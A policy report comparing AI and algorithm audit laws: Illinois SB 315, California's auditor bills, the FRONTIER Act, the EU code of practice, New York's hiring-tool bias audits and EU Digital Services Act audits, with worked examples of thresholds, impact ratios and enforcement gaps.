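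The Commission describes the code as a practical tool similar to harmonised standards, but the code gives no presumption of conformity. Following it gives a developer a recognised way to explain its compliance, but the Commission can disagree without having to overcome a legal presumption. Before the 2026 amendment, the Commission could have approved a code by a formal act, giving it general validity throughout the EU. The legislators removed that power, partly because the code's legal effect was so limited. The Commission must now assess whether the code covers the relevant obligations and publish its conclusions.

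A code can be written faster than a standard. The Commission endorsed this one in 2025, when CEN and CENELEC were still working on their first standard for the act. Developers of the most advanced models change their methods every few months, so a document that takes years to write might be out of date by the time it is published.

The code is not easy to audit, however. Its Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about the most serious risks, to give the responsible people adequate resources, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". An auditor could check whether the company has named these people, and perhaps whether they have enough staff and computing power, but would find it much harder to fail a company for having an unhealthy culture.

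The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is devoted entirely to interpreting this one commitment. It examines the commitment's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. An auditor would probably find the checklist more useful than the commitment, but the checklist only recommends how to follow a voluntary code.

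## What will the new audit laws in Illinois and California rely on?

Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire auditors, who must follow "generally accepted" auditing standards, but does not identify those standards. California will approve and register AI auditors, but its two new laws do not require anyone to hire one. Neither state has commissioned standards to support its AI laws, as the European Union has.

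### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in early July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls it the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but negotiators later removed it, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

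The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 operations and belong to groups with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers only catastrophic risks, not harms such as software wrongly rejecting job applicants. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition includes only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

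From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, safety reports and honest statements. The auditor must work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

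The act names no auditing standard and no authority that decides which standards are generally accepted. It is more specific about the auditor's report, which must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out their responsibilities;
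- the names of the people involved in the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing such conflicts;
- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed; and
- the lead auditor's signature.

### Auditing a company against its own rules

The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company. But the act only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one. One of the ten is how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A company that uses few of these could probably comply by describing the few it uses.

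Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60% on the developer's own test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. A new model scores 70%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor can find the score in the company's logs and report a material deviation. If the framework had set the threshold at 80%, the same release would have complied, and the act gives the auditor no power to reject 80% as too high. NIST's framework has the same weakness because it lets companies choose their own risk tolerance.

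The company could also raise the threshold to 80% after seeing the score. It would then have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. The act does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime. If the company released the model on day 3 and published the new framework on day 29, the auditor would have to decide whether the company broke its framework. Outsiders could still criticise the published justification.

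Section 10 could require more of the auditor because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Since the audit covers the whole section, the auditor arguably has to check whether the company's public claims about its models are true. If the company had announced that its 70% model would not help a terrorist, an auditor might need to examine the underlying tests or ask for new ones. Companies will probably prefer a narrower reading of the section.

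The act doesn't define substantial compliance. A company that keeps 97 of the 100 promises in its framework seems substantially compliant, but perhaps not if one of the three broken promises was to test whether its models help with biological weapons. The penalties also apply to *any* failure to follow the framework, so a company could receive a favourable audit report and still have broken the law.

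Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which depend on severity and reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest company that the audit duty could cover has annual revenue of $500 million, of which $1 million is 0.2%. Skipping the audit is a violation. An unfavourable report would give the attorney general evidence of other violations, though it isn't one in itself. The act doesn't penalise auditors for poor work.

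### Access, redactions and independence

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. This removes some of METR's dependence on OpenAI's goodwill. But the act does not mention interviewing staff or testing models, so a company might argue that the auditor is entitled only to documents.

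The company can make auditors read those documents on its premises and can restrict them from taking notes, making copies or keeping anything. These rules protect trade secrets and model weights, but accountants' standards, which are the best-known audit standards, require auditors to keep records of the evidence behind their conclusions. A company that imposed every permitted restriction could make those standards very hard to follow.

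Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company can make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them. Officials who ask to see the report also receive a redacted version. However, another part of the act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests. The drafters may have expected officials to obtain these reports during an investigation.

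To keep auditors independent, the act prohibits the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The act doesn't expressly stop auditors from judging systems they helped design, or limit how many years they can keep the same client. It is also unclear whether free computing credits, like those METR accepted from OpenAI, would count as a financial interest.

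### What is a generally accepted audit?

Illinois has chosen the legal route for giving a voluntary standard force that depends most on a profession's existing practice. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a technical term for the rules on auditing financial statements, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes for most private companies. Those rules would be little help in judging whether a company tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

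The AICPA's separate attestation standards are a more plausible candidate. Accountants use these to report on other subjects, such as a cloud company's data security. The standards require the accountant to be independent, plan the work, gather enough evidence, document it and state a conclusion.

The attestation standards would also settle how thorough the Illinois audit has to be. The act doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable assurance or the weaker limited assurance. But an accountant who follows the standards can't give limited assurance on compliance with a law or on internal controls, so an opinion on either requires the fuller examination needed for reasonable assurance.

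The attestation standards, like the IAASB's standard, require that suitable criteria exist before the accountant accepts the job, but they do not supply criteria for safe AI. In Illinois, these would come from the act and the company's framework. An accountant could check whether a company kept a promise to have two named executives approve each release in writing. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to check, and the accountant might refuse to give an opinion on it. The risk of refusal could push companies to write more precise frameworks, but only if they can't find a less demanding auditor.

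An auditor could also borrow methods for sampling records and interviewing staff from the rules for certifiers of AI management systems. But those rules are for certification against ISO/IEC 42001, and the Illinois auditor has to report on different requirements.

The proposal closest to what Illinois needs comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies. Its January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A report that stated its level would show readers how closely the auditor had checked, so a company couldn't present an audit based only on reading documents in a locked room as equal to months of testing with full access.

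AVERI's levels measure how far readers can trust an auditor's findings. They do not limit risk, so a company could in principle obtain the highest level of assurance that it follows a weak framework. Publication alone does not make the levels generally accepted, but a court might treat them as evidence of best practice if several developers and auditors use them before 2028. For the first audits, accountants will probably team up with AI specialists and apply the attestation standards, because these at least have a long record of use.

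### California's approved auditors

A 2025 California law, on which Illinois modelled much of its own, already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. An early version of the California law included a yearly outside audit, but the final version did not. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

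California's SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must by January 1, 2028 develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It has to consider whether an applicant can assess risks and choose suitable metrics, has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards "to the extent practicable".

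Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. One might use a set of 200 questions about biology, while another might have experts spend a month trying to get dangerous help from the model. The agency could designate both, and customers couldn't easily compare their results. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups might agree on common methods, but the law doesn't require them to.

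Under SB 813, no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant, though not conclusive. For example, if a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer, the developer could offer its audit as evidence of care, and the hospital could reply that the audit never covered hacking. Failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability.

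The other law, AB 1405, covers everyone who sells audits of the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law on AI. The Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors can offer or conduct these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by providing information, including any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. It does not have to pass an examination or obtain accreditation.

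California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". AB 1405 is easier to obey than the Illinois act because an auditor who finds no suitable standard can still do the audit. The California law doesn't specify who decides whether a suitable standard exists.

California's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors can't evaluate systems they materially helped to build. Anyone who had a significant role at the company in the work being audited must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors can't seek a job with the company while auditing it. The report must disclose material gaps in the auditor's access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional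 standards, including the AICPA's attestation standards. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

A developer covered by the Illinois act might want to hire an IVO, because California's designation would be good evidence of competence. But California's criteria aren't due until January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and designations will come later, so the first Illinois audits may have to start without a designated IVO.

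### What California removed in August

SB 813 was originally meant to produce the standards as well as the auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, describes a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would have included people from AI businesses, academia, civil society, labour and accountancy, along with the attorney general or a representative.

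The commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard", with criteria for meeting existing state law, and an "advanced safety standard", with criteria for doing substantially better. IVOs would have specialised in applying the advanced standard. The committee's amendments required advanced standards to have "objective and clearly defined criteria" for judging, among other things, whether a system's level of risk was appropriate to its purpose and the severity of possible harm.

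Such criteria would have addressed the main gap in the Illinois act by letting an auditor compare a company's threshold with one set outside the company. But the commission might not have been able to write them. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have enough expertise in fields from healthcare to transport, and that standards bodies use thousands of experts over many years. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or would in practice become regulations, and whether the public would have a right to comment on them. The committee suggested working groups and the state's ordinary rule-making procedure as possible answers.

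On August 24, legislators instead removed the commission and both kinds of standard. They kept the rule on audits as evidence in court, but changed its reference from standards the commission would publish to standards "identified" under the law. The final text mentions identifying standards but sets out no formal way to do it. Until the agency or a court settles this, a company can't be sure which audits the rule covers.

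### Should the standards or the audits come first?

The trade association NetChoice asked Governor Pritzker to veto the Illinois bill or strike out its audit requirement (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*). It argued that companies can't comply with auditing standards that don't exist, or hire auditors to use a method nobody has defined. It emphasised that more time alone would not solve the problem, because the bill had no plan for developing such standards.

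The letter is largely right about frontier AI, because no recognised body has published a safety audit standard for these models that most developers and auditors accept. But it goes too far in calling the duty impossible. The act defines what the auditor examines and what the report contains, and the attestation standards supply a general method. If a company hired a competent team that followed those standards carefully, the attorney general would struggle to prove that the audit departed from generally accepted practice. The vagueness is a bigger problem for the public, because it could also protect a careless auditor.

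In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association made a more moderate case. It wanted Illinois to study first whether qualified auditors exist, which standards they would apply and whether the state should license them. It warned that without this groundwork, audits might become "process for process's sake". Evidence from ISO 14001 suggests this fear is reasonable, since thorough and superficial adopters held the same certificate.

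In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), written the day after the August amendments, the Business Software Alliance welcomed the removal of the commission but still called a state system for designating auditors premature. It argued that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside checks. It also pointed out that applicants for designation need no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. It said California should instead build on international standards and accreditation.

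The complaint about qualifications is strong, because customers and courts may assume that the state has tested an IVO's methods. Accreditation would help, but it would have to cover tests of AI models as well as audits of management systems. The alliance would prefer impact assessments and risk-management programmes instead, which it says companies could base on the NIST framework. Companies could do these themselves, so the public would not get an outside check.

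Trade groups opposed compulsory audits in Illinois because there was no system for approving auditors. In California, a trade group opposed such a system partly because there was no general requirement for audits. These were mostly different organisations, and each position is defensible alone, but a legislature that accepted both would pass neither measure, because each would have to wait for the other.

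Supporters answer that a profession is unlikely to develop until someone has to buy its services. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, describes a similar federal bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. OpenAI is a member of the Business Software Alliance, but it endorsed both California bills on the day Newsom signed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explains that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access, but thinks California can help establish a national system until Congress acts. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it was now backing, and it attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

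OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn which standards to test against was to build a prototype of the testing system. By June 2026, according to the Assembly committee, the company wanted compulsory independent evaluation. It also proposed that governments publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing evaluators, and provide or arrange funding to keep them financially independent of any one developer. This plan is better than waiting for a market to appear, but neither state has adopted all of it. Both companies can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals can, so they may also have commercial reasons for supporting audits.

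The history of accounting offers some support for imposing the legal duty first. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to have independent accountants certify their financial statements. In 1941, after a large fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The profession had issued guidance on particular procedures, but it did not publish a general set of standards under that name until 1947, and its members approved them in 1948.

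So a law can require auditors to follow generally accepted standards before a complete list of those standards exists. But accountants in 1941 had decades of practice, state licences, a national professional body and a federal regulator pressing them to improve. They also broadly agreed on what an accurate balance sheet was. AI auditors have much less of this, and they don't yet agree on how to measure the risks they are supposed to check.

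### Virginia's study and the FRONTIER Act

Virginia chose to study the question first. According to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), House Bill 797 would originally have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs. The version the governor approved in April, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only directs a legislative commission to evaluate the idea. The commission must consider, among other things, whether levels of risk can be determined in measurable ways and what a verification system would cost. If it recommends going ahead, it must also examine licensing. Its report was due by November 1, 2026.

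A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. In early September, the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026). The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, says the bill would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, and prevent a patchwork of rules (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

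The bill has two layers of checks. Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. This requirement closely follows the Illinois text, but gives auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months.

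| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, with a second assessment for the largest developers |
| What does the auditor judge? | Substantial compliance with Section 10, including the company's own framework | Risks, or controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the framework and, for the largest developers, its adequacy |
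| Which standards apply? | "Generally accepted" ones, unnamed | Widely recognised ones, where available | "Generally accepted" approaches and methods for the audit; federal minimum requirements for the assessment |
| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | The state designates IVOs and registers other auditors | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs |

If the bill became law, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of SB 315. SB 315 allows this for federal laws, regulations or guidance that require equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. The NIST framework could not qualify because it requires neither.

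The adequacy assessment would let an outsider challenge a company's 80% threshold, which the Illinois audit does not allow. But the bill defines adequate mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose one IVO estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model contributes to an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Another puts the chance at 1 in a million, or one expected death a year. If both expect the model to save 50 lives a year through faster medical research, the first will fail the model and the second will pass it.

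Nobody has a reliable way to choose between such estimates. Federal regulations would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the differences between estimates. The Commerce Department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict, as boiler insurers have, but an IVO may have no past catastrophes to check its estimates against.

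## What happened where audits of algorithms were already required?

The audits in Illinois won't begin until 2028, but some companies have had to commission outside audits of their algorithms for years. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first mandatory audits in late 2024. Few employers in New York City have published their results, even though the city prescribed a fairly precise measure. Nearly every company required to publish an audit in the EU does so, but auditors there often have to decide what compliance means.

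### New York's impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The rules for calculating bias come from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and compares it with the highest rate:

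impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the hiring software assesses 200 men and 200 women, and advances 100 men and 90 women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. If the software advances only 70 women, their ratio falls to 0.7.

American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies by posting the figure and can keep using the software, though someone might sue the employer under other laws.

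The ratio also does not measure how well the software chooses applicants. A tool that advanced applicants by coin toss would score close to 1, even though it would reject half of the qualified ones.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 48/52, or 0.92, for the women. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio at the real cut-off is 6/14, or 0.43.

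### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can therefore use the same product while only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

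An employer that hasn't posted an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have paid for an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

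The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Some employers may also have sent notices by email, which the students checking for notices couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result would have reason not to post it, because someone suing for discrimination could use it as evidence. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day for a violation adds up to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more.

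Auditors also complained about the data. The law places its duties on employers, but the software vendors often hold the records and may refuse to share them. The rules barely address how to choose a sample, and one auditor said a dishonest colleague could easily pick records that gave excellent results. The rules prohibit guessing applicants' race or sex, yet some auditors inferred them from names. One client that had no records of applicants' sex assumed that half were women. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

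### What 116 published audits contained

For a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

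Even this simple formula produced results that are hard to compare. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1. The auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group below 2% of the data. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants, 45% of Black applicants, and 60% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. An auditor who still uses the smallest group as the comparison gets a ratio of 0.75 for Black applicants, while one who leaves that group out gets 0.9.

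Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 90/250, or 36%, and their ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues calculated ratios this way for every audit that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

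The rules allow auditors to use artificial "test data" if there isn't enough data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. Some of these audits used randomly generated applicant scores. Random scores are roughly equal across groups, so such an audit would make almost any tool look fair.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can then post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if its cut-off score is much stricter than other employers'. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

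### Weak enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department enforcing the law relied on complaints but received very few. One reason may be that complaints got lost. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. A hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

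The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, their data, the auditors' independence and the way employers posted the results. One company can account for several potential violations, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but used neither when it decided these cases.

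Timko and Schmidt describe the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt were writing for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

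Enforcement may improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff, a new data-analysis division, and a commissioner who pays particular attention to algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Connecticut borrowed from New York's law for its own rules on hiring tools, which start in October 2027, but they require notices, not bias audits.

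### The rules for auditing Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services by name, so a company can't decide for itself that the duties don't apply. The duties include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. Article 37 requires each company to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance.

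According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company must then publish an audit implementation report, in which it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.

The Commission added more detailed rules in a delegated regulation, a binding supplement to the act. Under the EU's rules, auditors must reach a conclusion on each duty with a "reasonable level of assurance" (quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024), so limited assurance is not enough. The Illinois act is unclear on whether limited assurance is enough.

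The auditor also has to plan the work around three kinds of risk. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists them from the Commission's draft, and the final regulation kept them. Inherent risk is the chance that a company breaks a duty if it has no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that its safeguards miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Accountants often multiply the three to get the overall chance of overlooking a breach. If the inherent risk is 50% and the control risk is 40%, an auditor who wants that overall chance to be at most 5% can accept a detection risk of up to 25%, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the company's safeguards are worse, the auditor has to test more.

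These rules resemble good accounting practice. They govern how thoroughly an auditor works, but they don't set out how to measure compliance with each of the act's duties. For example, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks but doesn't specify how much they must reduce risk to count as effective.

### What the European audits concluded

In the first round, in 2024, auditors gave a negative overall opinion to every company except the operator of Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. In the second round, 19 of 21 services received a negative opinion. The two exceptions were Stripchat, which received a positive opinion, and Snapchat, which received a positive opinion with comments, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*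 (2026).

The negative overall opinions sound worse than the results behind them, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) gives the second-round results for individual duties: 79% of conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. If a company had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have less than a 5% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion. A regulator therefore learns little from the overall opinion and has to read the separate conclusions. For example, the report that X (2025) published runs to 86 pages and describes the auditor's tests and conclusions for each part of the act.

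In the first round, 11% of the conclusions were negative. KPMG describes the change as a steady improvement, though it also works as an auditor under the act. The companies may have fixed some problems, but auditors may also have changed their methods, and four services were audited for the first time in the second round.

### Different tests for the same duty

Auditors needed criteria for the act's vaguer duties and took some of them from the companies. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, examined the first 19 audit reports and found compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Publishing these benchmarks at least lets outsiders criticise them. But they have the same weakness as the risk tolerances that companies choose for themselves under the NIST framework, and accountants would ask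 whether such criteria are suitable.

For the duties on systemic risk, auditors checked whether companies had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a remedy, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the EU's Digital Services Act. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that most first-round conclusions on these duties were positive, with or without comments, and that only X received any negative ones. In four cases, auditors declined to give an opinion because the Commission was already investigating the company, so the audits gave the least information about some of the companies that most concerned the regulator.

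It is hard to know whether X managed its risks worse than the others or had a stricter auditor. An auditor who asks whether a company has written down a remedy will pass more companies than one who asks whether the remedy worked.

Even a narrow duty produced inconsistent audits. Article 26(2) of the DSA requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the reports on eight platforms that influencers commonly use. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they seemed to understand the duty differently and varied in how rigorously they tested it. For example, one auditor could reasonably check only that the platform has a button for declaring an advertisement, while another could also test whether viewers see the resulting label, and both would report that the platform complies.

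*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found similar variation in four first-round reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used inconsistent methods and levels of technical depth to assess AI systems. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) reviewed the audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices.

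### Which failures could a better standard have prevented?

A better standard could have prevented much of the confusion in New York's figures by specifying the comparison group, banning random scores, and requiring auditors to use the employer's real cut-off. For Article 26(2), a standard could specify whether auditors have to test the label as well as the button, and on how many posts. A committee could probably solve these ordinary drafting problems within a few meetings.

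Systemic risk is harder, but the EU has begun to use a voluntary document for it. The code of practice on disinformation, signed by platforms, advertisers and other organisations, has been part of the Digital Services Act's framework since July 2025. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) explains that signatories must now have their commitments independently audited every year, and that the code serves as a benchmark for compliance with Article 35. This gives auditors something more definite to check, but only at companies that have signed. X, then called Twitter, left the code in 2023.

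A standard could require auditors to report a range, such as 0.72 to 1, when they don't know some applicants' race or sex. That would stop employers from presenting 0.9 as certain, but a regulator still wouldn't know the true ratio, because no standard could supply the missing data. Collecting more data would help, though applicants may have good reasons not to answer.

How many employers escape New York's law depends on how it defines a covered tool and on who applies that definition. An auditing standard can't change either, because an employer that decides it is exempt never hires an auditor. The EU largely avoids this problem by naming the covered companies, but that would be difficult to do for many thousands of employers. Gerchick and colleagues suggest requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and publishing all the audits in one place.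 This would make hidden audits and missed deadlines easier to spot, though an employer could still claim that its tool isn't covered.

Clearer criteria would have made the New York department's reviews somewhat easier, but they wouldn't have fixed its hotline or made its staff use the workbook they already had.

### Why frontier audits may turn out differently

New York's low number of published audits is a poor guide to what will happen in Illinois, where the audit requirement depends on a developer's computing power and revenue. Those criteria leave companies much less room to exempt themselves. The few companies covered are also famous, so the attorney general would notice if one published no audit.

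The impact ratio has no equivalent for catastrophic risk, because auditors can count thousands of hiring decisions but have no past catastrophes to count. New York's experience shows that auditors can disagree even about a simple ratio, but not how much they would disagree about a model's ability to help build a weapon.

The European audits of systemic risk are a closer parallel, because auditors there also had to judge companies' own analyses of harms that are difficult to measure. Those audits focused on paperwork, and audits in Illinois could have the same problem. But outsiders can observe much of what happens on a social network, whereas a frontier developer may keep its most capable model inside the company. Auditors of such models may need kinds of access and expertise that were never tried in the platform audits.

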